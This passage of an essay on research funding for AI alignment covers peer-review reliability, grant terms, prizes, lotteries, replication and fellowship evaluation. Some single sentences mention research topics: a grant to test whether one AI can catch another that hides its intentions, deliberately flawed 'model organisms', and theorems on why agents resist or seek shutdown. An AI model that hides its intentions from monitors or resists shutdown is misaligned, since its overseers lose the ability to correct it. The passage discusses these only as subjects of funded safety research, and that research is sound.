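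The clearest evidence from machine learning comes from NeurIPS, one of its leading conferences. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two committees that did not see each other's reviews. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues compared the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
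| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Suppose NeurIPS accepted four of one researcher's papers in 2021 and rejected four of another's. With new reviewers, the first researcher could expect about two acceptances and the second about 0.6. Acceptance is therefore evidence of quality, but a funder shouldn't treat four acceptances as far better than two. Special honours were even less reliable. Two committees that reviewed the same submissions that year chose 29 and 25 papers for prominent presentations and agreed on only three.

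Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores at the 2014 NeurIPS conference reflected opinions that other reviewers did not share. Seven years later, accepted papers with higher scores had not received more citations than other accepted papers. Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, those with higher scores had been cited more. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. A funder can probably trust expert readers to screen out weak researchers, but should be sceptical of fine rankings among the rest.

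More agreement among reviewers is not always better. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI models disagreed with one another less than the human committees at NeurIPS did. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would also agree if both chose papers by number of references, and both would be wrong. AI reviewers trained on similar data may well share blind spots.

Experts also seem to be biased against unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues recruited 142 experts to judge 150 medical research proposals. Proposals that were one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, blame part of this conservatism on averaging reviewers' scores, because new ideas are less likely to get high marks from everyone. Suppose one proposal gets three sevens out of ten, and another gets a ten, a nine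 and a one. The first has the higher average, though two of the three readers thought the second was excellent. A funder should at least find out why the third reader disliked it.

### The case for counting

If experts disagree this much, a count of papers has advantages. It costs almost nothing, and Bornmann notes that assessors use such measures partly because expert review is impractical when there are many institutions to judge. It also helps outsiders, because a researcher whom no grantmaker knows can point to eight papers but cannot dispute a grantmaker's private impression that someone else has better judgement.

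The most serious argument for counting is that a count is hard to skew in favour of friends. Few people make AI safety grants, and many of them know the applicants socially. If half of a reviewer's score is personal opinion, that half can favour a friend without anyone intending it. The former head of the Center for AI Policy, who criticised funders' informal methods, looked into the careers of grantmakers at the five largest AI safety funders and found almost nobody who had made grants outside the same philanthropic circle. Grantmakers who learned from one another may favour the same researchers.

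Counting papers does not fully protect against favouritism, because researchers with well-placed friends get more chances to be co-authors. It also penalises people for time away from work. In a sample of mostly early-career applicants to the DFG, 47% of women and 26% of men mentioned children or parental leave as a circumstance that reviewers should consider.

Funders can also afford to read applicants' past work if they wait until they have a shortlist. In the first round of the UK's Alignment Project, applicants listed five outputs each. Spending an hour on each output would have taken about 4,000 hours for all 800 applications, but only about 500 for the 101 on the shortlist. At £100 an hour, those 500 hours would have cost around £50,000, or 0.2% of the £27 million awarded.

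Funders can also limit favouritism without counting, though each method has gaps:

- Written criteria make it easier to notice when a panel treats two applicants differently. But the Dutch reviewer who praised prestigious journals did so in spite of written rules, so someone has to enforce them.
- A declared conflict of interest can keep an applicant's co-authors and close friends from scoring the application. In a field this small, excluding everyone who knows the applicant might leave no competent reader. A funder can instead let acquaintances supply facts, such as who wrote the code, but not a score.
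- Reviewers from outside the field owe the applicant nothing. A statistician can judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion but may not know whether the question matters, and the bias against novelty may be stronger in someone who has never met the idea.
- Blind reading, in which reviewers don't know who the author is, removes the advantage of a famous name. It does not remove every bias. FHI 360's *Do I write like a girl* describes a study of anonymous proposals to the Gates Foundation in which women still scored lower. The researchers could not explain the gap by conventional means, so they looked at differences in word choice. In alignment research, a reader can also identify most authors with a quick search.

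The first three methods are the most useful to an alignment funder, and blind reading is worth adding for individual papers. All of them are easier to manipulate than a simple rule, so a funder could also use publication counts to check its own decisions. After grantees are chosen, staff could compare applicants who already knew a grantmaker with strangers who received similar marks from readers. If the strangers were rejected more often despite having published at least as much, the funder should ask why. Applicants would gain nothing from extra papers as long as the counts never affected an individual decision.

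### Reading one applicant's work

Suppose an alignment researcher asks for $300,000 over two years to test whether one AI model can catch another that is hiding its intentions. The researcher has written 14 papers and forum posts. The funder asks for the three most relevant pieces, including one about a failed project if there is one, and up to 150 words about each. The researcher sends an experimental paper with its code, a forum post arguing that such monitoring could work, and a short report on a method that failed.

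| Reader | What they read | Questions they answer in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmaker, 2 hours | The three notes and the report on the failure | What did the applicant do personally? Do any of the pieces repeat one another? What does the applicant now think was wrong? |
| Specialist who has never worked with the applicant, 6 hours | The experimental paper and its code | Does the code produce the reported result? Would a simpler method or a more capable model do as well? |
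| Statistician from outside the field, 3 hours | The same paper without the authors' names, and with a request not to search for it | Does the evidence support the conclusion? What result would have shown that it was wrong? |
| Alignment researcher who doubts the approach, 3 hours | The forum post and the best published objection to it | Where does the argument fail, if it does? What would have to be true for the work to matter? |
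| Grantmaker, 2 hours | The other readers' answers, followed by an hour's conversation with the applicant | Can the applicant respond to the points on which the readers disagree? |

The readers write their answers before they see anyone else's, so the funder learns how much they disagree. The process takes 16 hours. At $150 an hour, it costs $2,400, less than 1% of the grant.

The grantmaker should weigh the answers differently rather than average them. A mistake that the specialist can demonstrate should count heavily, unless the applicant had already pointed it out, which is a good sign. If the specialist finds that the method worked only because the team had switched to a more capable model, the applicant should get little credit for the result. The sceptic's view that the whole approach is misguided should count for less, because experts disagree about which approaches to alignment are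 worth pursuing. If the sceptic's only objection to the argument is that it relies on an assumption they don't share, the post has passed a fairly hard test.

An applicant with no publications can send code, a draft or a detailed criticism of someone else's paper, and the readers can ask much the same questions about it. The grantmaker then records the decision in a paragraph that describes what the work showed but not how much of it there was.

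## On what terms should the money be paid?

A funder has to decide what payment will depend on. Some grants pay for years of work regardless of the outcome, others pay for each agreed step, and a prize pays only for a finished result. These terms affect how much risk a researcher can take and how easily a grantee who cared only about volume could exploit the funding.

### Why pay someone who has failed?

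In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asked how to pay people to try new things that will probably fail. He had managers and companies in mind, but the model fits researchers and funders too. It covers two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the researcher can do nothing, use a familiar method whose chance of success is known, or try a new method whose chance is unknown. The funder sees the results but not the researcher's choice.

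Suppose a familiar method works 60% of the time, and a new one is equally likely to work every time or never. A researcher who uses the familiar method in both of two periods can expect 1.2 successes. One who tries the new method, keeps it if it works and goes back to the familiar one if it doesn't can expect 1.3. The funder should want the researcher to try the new method. But if it renews grants only after a success, the new method gives a 50% chance of renewal and the familiar one gives 60%. A researcher who mainly wants to keep their job will choose the familiar one.

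Manso's solution is to make pay depend on the order of results. In this example, the funder should pay most for two successes in a row, which are more likely with the new method (50%) than with the familiar one (36%). It should pay nothing for a success followed by a failure, because only the familiar method can produce that here. It should pay something for a failure followed by a success, so that the researcher keeps working after failing at first.

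If the new method has only a 10% chance of being sound, an early failure is the best sign that the researcher tried it, and the cheapest contract may even pay for failure. People who do nothing also fail, so the funder has to add a large reward for later success. Trying such an unlikely method makes sense only if the benefits last or spread. Manso points out that sacrificing more early success is worthwhile when a whole team can use the discovery, and in alignment research the rest of the field often can.

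Manso also compared one long contract with a series of short ones. Short contracts work just as well when the goal is to get people to repeat a familiar method, but they cost more or fail altogether when the goal is to get them to explore. If the funder pays for success this year, the researcher chooses safe work, and if it pays for failure, the researcher can be paid for doing nothing. Under a long contract, the funder can wait for the second result before deciding how to interpret the first.

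The threat of ending a grant keeps people working but also pushes them towards the familiar method, so Manso's model does not imply that funders should tolerate failure forever. Nor does it imply that they should pay a plain salary. *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which people explored more, and were more likely to discover a new business strategy, when their contracts tolerated early failure and rewarded later success than when they earned a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay.

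### Long grants to people

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked for the same effect among American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, appoints scientists for about five years and lets them change direction whenever they like. Its first review is lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of funding. The main grant from the National Institutes of Health typically lasted three years, paid for a specific project, and stopped if reviewers did not renew it.

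HHMI picks scientists who are already outstanding, so comparing them directly with other scientists would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended on federal grants. They estimated each person's chance of appointment from their influential papers, federal funding, gender and type of laboratory, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI investigators. After dropping 49 people with no good counterpart, they measured how each group's output changed.

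| Papers | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Most-cited 25% in the life sciences | +31% |
| Most-cited 5% | +55% |
| Most-cited 1% | +97% |

For three years after the appointments, the two groups' output hardly differed. The gap opened only after four or five years, by which time a three-year grant would have ended. HHMI investigators also changed topics more, and other researchers cited them in a wider range of journals.

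The investigators had about 35% more "flops", meaning papers with a lower citation rank than anything they had published before. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of risk-taking. But by the same kind of estimate, they also published about a quarter more papers, so the share that flopped rose only slightly. Before any statistical adjustment, the average number of flops was almost identical in the two groups.

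The comparison has other limits. The HHMI committee may have spotted people who were about to branch out anyway. HHMI investigators had more money and did not publish more papers per dollar. They also got longer grants, more freedom and better feedback together, so nobody can say how much each mattered. They were elite scientists, who may make better use of freedom than most.

HHMI's renewal rules give investigators little reason to publish in volume. Investigators published an average of 29 papers in their first five years but could submit only five for renewal, so the other 24 didn't count. A grantee who wanted an easy time would do better to coast, or to present a safe project as a daring one, since the first review mostly checks that people have taken on uncertain work. The second review guards against this. About 15% of investigators lost their appointment at the first review and 28%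 of the rest at the second. Investigators with more papers, and especially more highly cited ones, had a clearly better chance of renewal only at the second review.

This arrangement needs little checking during the grant but a lot of expert time before and after. HHMI uses panels of eminent scientists, who may be scarce in a field as small as alignment. Funders on Lightcone Commons pay 5% of each grant in fees to the evaluators and the platform. On a five-year grant of $1 million, 5% would buy about 330 hours of expert time at $150 an hour, which should cover a careful selection and a serious review.

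Guaranteeing researchers continued pay for a while after they are dropped also costs relatively little. Supporting 20 alignment researchers at $200,000 a year for five years costs $20 million. If the funder then drops three of them and pays each for two more years, that adds $1.2 million, or 6%.

Long grants to people best suit theory and conceptual work, where an honest researcher may have nothing to show for years. They may also suit experienced mentors. HHMI investigators trained an average of 1.1 future winners of early-career prizes, against 0.2 for the comparison group, though the best students may simply have chosen HHMI laboratories.

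### Does a longer grant make people bolder?

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested the effects of grant length and size separately. They asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant of random size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and random length, from two to ten years. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five, which included riskier projects, faster work and greater accuracy.

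Longer grants and larger grants both made professors less concerned with speed, but longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Myers and Tham's estimates imply that doubling a grant's length raises the share choosing riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among others. Someone who faces a tenure decision in two years may not care whether a grant lasts four years or six.

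Making a grant 15% to 30% longer or larger, about as far as real funders usually go, changed professors' chance of choosing any given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The answers were also hypothetical, and only about 3% of the professors invited completed the survey.

Accuracy was the least popular option among professors, and more generous grants didn't make them care more about it. Myers and Tham infer that researchers neglect checking because it earns too little credit, not because they lack time or money. A funder who wants more checking should therefore pay for it specifically.

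Larger grants led professors to expand existing projects, while smaller grants led them to start new ones. This may be because new projects depend on scarce people, such as a good postdoctoral researcher, whom professors can't always find even with extra money. A funder looking for new directions in alignment might do better with several modest grants than with one large one. A grantee who wants to publish many papers would prefer the large grant, which could pay for more variations on a project that already yields papers.

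Professors valued money much more than time, and would give up only about $57,000 of a $780,000 grant for an extra year. Those who needed expensive equipment or could easily raise money elsewhere cared least about time. So a long, modest grant should appeal more to alignment theorists, who need little computing power, than to people who run large experiments. A funder could offer both long, modest grants and shorter, larger ones, and let applicants choose.

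Evidence from the European Research Council, a public funder, seems to conflict with Myers and Tham's on career stage. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports that Veugelers and colleagues found that early-career winners took more risks than unsuccessful applicants, while senior winners did not. But Veugelers compared having a grant, which can transform a young researcher's prospects, with not having one, while Myers and Tham compared longer grants with shorter ones. Veugelers also found that the council's reviewers tended to mark down risky proposals, so many of the boldest applicants never got a grant.

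Most alignment researchers have no tenure, so a funder can't assume that one extra year will make them bolder. But a five-year award is a kind of job security for an independent researcher who lives on grants, and some may slow down once they have it. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) describes the same worry about tenure, which may lead professors to do less or turn to incremental work.

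Longer grants also mean fewer applications. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) reports that professors expected to spend seven hours a week raising money. Researchers may also want a recent paper to show each time they apply.

### Milestones

Under a milestone contract, the funder pays only when the researcher reports completing an agreed step. The Alignment Project pays its grantees this way. Milestone contracts work well when everyone knows the steps in advance and an outsider can check whether they are done. Suppose a team asks for $600,000 to build software that monitors AI agents. The funder could pay $200,000 to build a prototype, $200,000 to test it on models from three companies, and $200,000 to release it with documentation. If the prototype doesn't work, the funder loses $200,000 instead of $600,000.

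Manso's result is that short contracts are good enough for familiar methods but much worse for finding out whether an idea works at all. If a team's first payment depends on a risky alignment method succeeding, and the method has a 40% chance of success, the team has a 60% chance of not being paid for honest work, so a team with salaries to cover will propose something less risky.

Mario Capecchi applied to the National Institutes of Health in 1980 with three projects, as Azoulay and colleagues recount. Reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third, which later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. He could do that because his payments didn't depend on progress with the other two. He still took a risk, since he expected to lose his funding if he had no strong results by the end of the grant.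 A strict schedule of milestones would have prevented him from making that choice, though one success doesn't show that ignoring reviewers is usually wise.

A grantee could game milestones by splitting work into as many steps as possible or by promising work that is nearly finished. Azoulay and colleagues report that many federal grantees already apply with research that is quite developed, because reviewers want to see preliminary results.

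The funder can prevent much of this by paying for the test instead of the outcome. One milestone might be to run the planned experiment and publish the data, whatever the result. The next might be a written decision to continue, change direction or stop, with the reasons. Payment would depend on doing this work, so a team whose method failed would still be paid. The funder can also release money in stages, as the team needs it. Coefficient Giving did this when it tied part of Resolution's grant to hiring and computing power.

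Having an expert read quarterly reports on a two-year, $300,000 grant would cost $4,800, or 1.6% of the grant, at four hours per report and $150 an hour. If each report takes the team two days, the team also loses 16 working days. That is reasonable for a tool, a dataset or a large experiment, but not for a theorist who may have nothing new to report each quarter. Funders can also use milestones to pay for training, such as a fixed sum for each group of new researchers. They should then fix the number of places, or the organisers will gain by admitting weaker trainees.

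### Prizes and payment after the fact

A prize puts nearly all the risk on the researcher. The funder pays only for work it has seen, and people it has never heard of can win. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, used prizes to attract ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to reveal what it knows.

ARC had an unusually clear way to judge theoretical work. It published a list of counterexamples, imaginary situations in which known training methods would produce a model that gave false answers. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered at least $5,000 for any method that survived every counterexample on the list, even if ARC then thought of a new one that defeated it. Judges only had to decide whether a method failed on a listed counterexample, not whether it would make AI safe. A really promising new idea could win $50,000.

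The rules also gave entrants little reason to send in many proposals. ARC promised each person at least what their best entry deserved, but not a separate prize for every entry. When it received several similar ideas, it could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entrants then had to address. A funder running such a contest today would need rules like these even more, since chatbots can write the entries.

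| Contest | Entries | Main prizes | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, last round (2018) | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |
| ARC's ELK prize (2022) | 197 | 32 | $274,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards (2023) | 118 | 7 | about $66,000 |

ARC's main prizes ranged from $5,000 to $20,000, and another 24 entries got $1,000 each. Nobody won $50,000. The money bought about 32 ideas good enough to make ARC reconsider, and it drew people into the problem, which ARC had called a major purpose of the contest.

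Most entrants in the ARC and AI Alignment Awards contests got nothing. ARC paid an average of about $1,400 per entry, so someone who spent 20 hours on a proposal could expect about $70 an hour. The AI Alignment Awards paid an average of about $560 per entry, or $28 an hour for the same effort. People without savings or a salary can't work for long on those terms.

Judging also takes expert time. If ARC spent two hours on each entry, judging took nearly 400 hours, which would cost almost $60,000 at $150 an hour, over a fifth of the prize money. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $75,000 to support the half of the AI Alignment Awards about designing AI systems that let people shut them down. The four main prizes in that half totalled $39,000, so the organisers may have spent nearly as much on running it.

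It is hard to know how much of the work would have happened without the prizes. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* describes a winning study whose researchers had already built 154 sets of AI-written tests, which nobody would do for a $6,000 prize. The largest prize, $16,000, went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley for two theorems on why useful agents tend to resist or seek shutdown, and a proposed solution. Some prizes rewarded the author's promise instead. One judge wrote that a winning proposal wasn't particularly promising but showed that its author understood part of the problem unusually well. The organisers had advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be much smaller.

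The earlier AI Alignment Prize faced the same doubt. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended it after four rounds because fewer people were entering. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries for those rounds. A reader complained that the winners were mostly people who would have done the work anyway, but one entrant said that without the prize they would probably have written their essay much later or not at all. Another entrant developed a winning idea in spare time between classes.

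Several readers thought the organisers had given up too soon, since people plan six months of work around a prize only if they trust it will still exist. Others concluded that beginners need small, steady rewards, such as a subsidy for studying or mentoring, instead of a contest against professionals. That seems right for training, because newcomers to alignment have little chance of winning, and a six-month stipend lets them learn without competing.

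Funders can also pay for past work that nobody entered in a contest. ARC gave $11,000 to four people who had already proposed ideas on ELK. One of them, David Dalrymple, estimated that an earlier comment by Scott Viteri had made the idea about twice as likely, and asked ARC to pass a quarter of the award to Viteri. A count of publications would have missed that comment. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which experts debated the risk of human extinction. That award came on top of $6.3 million in ordinary grants, so it was too small to be more of an incentive than a form of recognition.

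Payment after the fact can support people between grants only if it is large and regular enough for them to count on it. It suits work that a judge can test when it is submitted, such as proofs, counterexamples, attacks on a safeguard or software that others already use. It works poorly for long experiments, because the team needs computing power before it has anything to submit.

### Drawing lots

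In a partial lottery, experts reject the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began using one in 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000.

The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applicant numbers rose by about 70%, from around 600 a round to over 1,100 in the latest. About 60% of applicants passed the quality check. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications rose by the same amount, so the main change was in who applied. Thomas, Barnett and Emond studied the mix of applicants in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …* and also found a significant rise in applications, steepest among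 Asian applicants. Emond works for the Academy, and Barnett is helping it analyse the trial.

The Academy's chief executive said that rejected applicants had accepted their results more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). But in a smaller trial that used a lottery to divide money for improving research culture, some participants thought the method unfair or feared it would lower quality (Davies and Ingram, *Sceptics and champions*, 2025).

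Nobody yet knows whether the lottery produces better or worse research. The grants last up to two years, so the three-year trial was too short to find out, and the Academy has extended it to 2028.

A lottery suits a funder worried about volume mainly because extra papers can't help anyone who has already passed the quality check. It also makes sense if reviewers can recognise weak work but can't reliably rank good work, as the experiments at NeurIPS suggest. But sending in many adequate proposals would improve an applicant's chances, as it would under the Alignment Project's rules, so the funder has to limit each person to one entry.

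A lottery saves experts the work of ranking applications, but they still have to read them all, and the British Academy now receives many more. Lotteries suit small grants for newcomers, training and early experiments, where a mistake costs little and good applicants look much alike. A funder should not use a lottery to award $10 million for a laboratory. It could fund the few proposals that every reviewer admires and choose among the rest by lottery.

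### When the money is public

A foundation can give a researcher five years of freedom and answer only to its donors. Governments have to explain their choices to legislators and auditors, who can more easily check that a team delivered a report than judge whether it was right to abandon its plan. Azoulay and colleagues say their results should not be taken as criticism of the National Institutes of Health, which has to spread its money across many institutions, including less famous ones. Funding projects instead of people also makes decisions look less personal, and so easier to defend in Congress. Myers and Tham note that the agency limits each grant period to five years.

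Governments can still tolerate failure in several ways. They can contract for a public report on whether a method works, so that a well-supported "no" fulfils the contract. An auditor can check that the report exists and that outside experts found it sound. Governments can also make grants longer within the rules. In 2015 the National Institutes of Health introduced a grant that offered more time but less money, so that researchers could follow new leads without the risk of suddenly losing support. Myers and Tham's results suggest that this grant would appeal less to researchers with expensive laboratories.

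A lottery gives officials a simple public rule to point to, and no applicant can claim that the panel favored its friends. The British Academy runs its lottery with money from the British government and private charities.

Governments can also share a grant with a foundation. The state could pay for the computing power and the steps an auditor can check, while the foundation pays the lead researcher's salary for five years, plus up to two more if the project ends. Each would then bear the risk it can most easily explain. The Alignment Project already brings government agencies and charities together, so it could try this on a few theoretical projects without setting up anything new.

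## How can a funder find out whether the work it paid for holds up?

A funder can choose good researchers, pay them on sensible terms and still get wrong results. The final report may not reveal this, because the grantee writes it, so the funder has to pay somebody else to check the work.

### Repeating an experiment, or trying to break it

The cheapest check is to rerun the researchers' code on their data, which catches slips such as a faulty formula or a miscopied number. This works only if they release both, so a funder should make release a condition of the grant. Obels et al. (2020) tried to reproduce the main results of published psychology studies this way in *Analysis of open data*, and they point out that most scientists have had no training in making their work reproducible. A funder could hold back the last tenth of a grant until someone outside the project has run the code using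 only the instructions provided.

Alignment researchers may need to release their models too. On Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers announced an open-source replication of a "model organism" from one of their earlier papers. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it. Outsiders can't test a claim about such a model if only the company has it.

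To find out whether a finding holds beyond one model or one set of questions, another team has to write its own code and try a different model. Rerunning the original code is not enough, and few researchers will do the extra work unpaid. According to *Registered Reports*, scientists have few incentives to repeat studies or to report negative results.

A replication is worth buying when a lot depends on the result. Suppose a funder plans to spend $1 million on projects that build on a finding it thinks has a 25% chance of being wrong. If a replication would expose a wrong finding 80% of the time, it would save $200,000 on average (25% × 80% × $1 million). A $50,000 replication would break even if the chance of error were about 6%. This assumes that projects built on a wrong finding are worthless and that a replication of a sound finding never fails. Replications can go wrong too, so the original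 team should have a chance to respond before the funder cancels anything.

A finding that nobody plans to use is not worth replicating, so the funder should itself choose which findings to replicate. It should pay the same fee whether or not they hold up. If it rewarded the number of replications, it might get careless ones, as in the simulation by Kohrt and colleagues.

Some claims are easier to test by attacking them than by repeating the original work. One counterexample refutes a claimed theorem, and one successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail. But if the funder pays only for successful refutations, a critic who works honestly for a week and finds nothing earns nothing, and is therefore tempted to exaggerate a small flaw. A flat fee for a serious attempt and a written account of it would be better, plus a modest bonus if an independent judge agrees that the critic found a real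 error. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour attempt costs $6,000. Even a failed attempt is useful, because readers learn which attacks didn't work.

### Judging a study before the results are in

In a registered report, a journal decides whether to publish a study before the researchers collect any data. Reviewers read the question and the planned method, and if they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. Authors can add unplanned analyses later, but they can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's permission. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

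Journals accept registered reports before the results are known, so researchers have much less reason to hide a disappointing result. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and 152 randomly sampled ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

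Researchers could honestly reach a 96% success rate only if nearly all their hypotheses were true and nearly all their studies were large enough to show it. Researchers in most fields don't predict results that well, so the ordinary papers probably leave out many failures. Selective reporting may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, such as surprising claims by other people.

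Other comparisons have found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* describes two such comparisons in psychology. Both also included ordinary preregistered studies, in which researchers record their plans in advance but no journal promises to publish the results. *Study preregistration* describes another from parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers.

| Comparison | Positive results with a plan registered in advance | Positive results without one |
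|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
| Parapsychology | 16% | 47% |

The parapsychology figures are useful because the effects may not exist. Without registration, researchers still reported significant results for almost half of their hypotheses.

Registration doesn't seem to make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity. Some of the researchers may have recognised the format and expected better work, which could have raised their ratings.

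An alignment funder that already pays for a test whatever its outcome could also have reviewers approve the question and method before the test is run, without involving a journal. This suits experiments with a clear question, such as whether a certain kind of training removes a hidden behaviour, much better than theory or open-ended exploration.

Researchers can cheat by registering a study after they have seen the results, and this matters more in alignment than in psychology. A psychologist may need months to recruit participants, but an alignment researcher can often test an existing model in an afternoon. The funder can prevent this by requiring the main test to use a model that has not come out yet, or a set of questions that the funder keeps secret until it has approved the plan.

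### A journal for alignment research

The Alignment Journal, a new journal for alignment research, opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026, according to MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*. Eight senior editors decide what it publishes. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled philanthropic fund, is paying for most of its first year, with some help from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

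The journal's editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem, an impossibility proof, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They welcome experiments that test such a claim. A paper must be correct, improve our understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

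Editors at the Alignment Journal reject most benchmark papers without review, along with capability tests that add nothing to theory and training methods whose main merit is a better score. A researcher who publishes the same test on each new model would get nothing accepted there. But funders pay for a lot of this work, and some of it is useful, so they shouldn't treat a rejection as a judgment of quality when the paper may only be outside the journal's scope.

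The journal asks for more negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts at a formal theory where the author can explain the failure. It is less useful for checking experiments. Before the launch, the organisers said they did not yet plan to publish replications. One of them also considered it a low priority to accept papers before their results were known, because selective reporting should be less common in theoretical work. For now, funders who want replications or acceptance before results will have to arrange them themselves.

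The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, plus $100 for each week they finish before the four-week deadline and $300 for writing a public summary of the review. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The organisers expected to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, which is 1.5% to 6% of the $50,000 to $200,000 they estimated it costs to produce a typical American research paper.

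The public summary should be more useful to a funder than the news that a paper was accepted, because a reviewer uses it to explain the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work, and who should read it. However, the journal plans to let authors withdraw a paper if they can't accept the summary, and then nobody outside the journal would see the criticism.

When it opened, the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review and had not published any. One concerns panels of AI reviewers that decide whether another AI may act, though the reviewers may not share our goals either. Another gives conditions under which pursuing an imperfect stand-in for human values ends in catastrophe. A third extends a theorem that capable agents must contain a model of their surroundings, and the fourth reviews the weaknesses of existing proposals for controlling superintelligent AI. Nobody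 will be able to say for years whether the papers the journal accepts hold up better than others.

### What a fellowship reports about itself

A journal judges single papers, but much of the money goes to programmes that produce dozens at a time. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, describes MATS as the largest and best-known technical programme. Its fellows spend 12 weeks on research with a mentor, and some stay for another 6 to 12 months.

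In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS reported that 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations and an organisational h-index of 37. About 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. These figures show that MATS is busy and that most of its alumni stay in the field, but a funder should be careful about using them to judge whether the work holds up.

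Totals like these can't fall, and they would keep rising even if next year's fellows produced nothing, because older papers would still collect citations. Fellows also write with their mentors, who might have done some of the same studies with other people. And the mentor's employer, the fellowship and the funder can all count the same paper, so adding up their reports can greatly overstate the field's output.

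It is also hard to compare cohorts that have had different amounts of time to publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* shows that 26 of 42 fellows whose last cohort was the sixth had published something, compared with 12 of 87 from the ninth, but the sixth had had about two years to publish and the ninth about six months. A funder should ask for the share of each cohort that published within a fixed time, such as 18 months after finishing.

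Surveys can also mislead because some people don't reply. In 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes about their careers, and 72 of roughly 157 (46%) replied. Of these, 78%, or about 56 people, were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. The true share of all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. People who left the field are probably less likely to answer, so the true share may well be below 78%.

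### Would they have done it anyway?

The success of MATS fellows after the programme partly reflects who got in. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and about 120 got offers. People selected from so many applicants would probably have done fairly well without the fellowship. MATS found that in two cohorts, the score for an applicant's earlier publications was the strongest single predictor of whether they published afterwards.

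The survey tried to deal with this by asking alumni directly. Of those who replied, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a much weaker claim than "probably", and nobody can be sure what they would have done without the program. Gratitude may also lead alumni to give MATS too much credit.

A better comparison is between fellows and people who nearly became fellows. If mentors rank their applicants, the last person to get an offer and the first to miss out should be similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the programme. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

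Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff is a weak test of a program if few of those above it get an offer. In summer 2026, MATS used an AI model to score applications, and about 600 people with the highest scores went on to apply to individual mentors. Most of them never got an offer. If one in ten of those just above the cutoff got one, and the fellowship raises a person's chance of an alignment career by 15 percentage points, the average gap between the groups just above and just below would be only 1.5 points. An evaluator would need about 17,000 people in each group to detect that reliably.

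Comparing applicants who barely got an offer with those who just missed one is far more useful. Suppose 60 mentors each supply one applicant from either side of the cutoff, and two years later 60% of those who got offers work on alignment, against 45% of those who just missed. The fellowship's estimated effect is then 15 points, not 60. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +33 points, so there might be no effect. With four such cohorts, the interval would be about +6 to +24.

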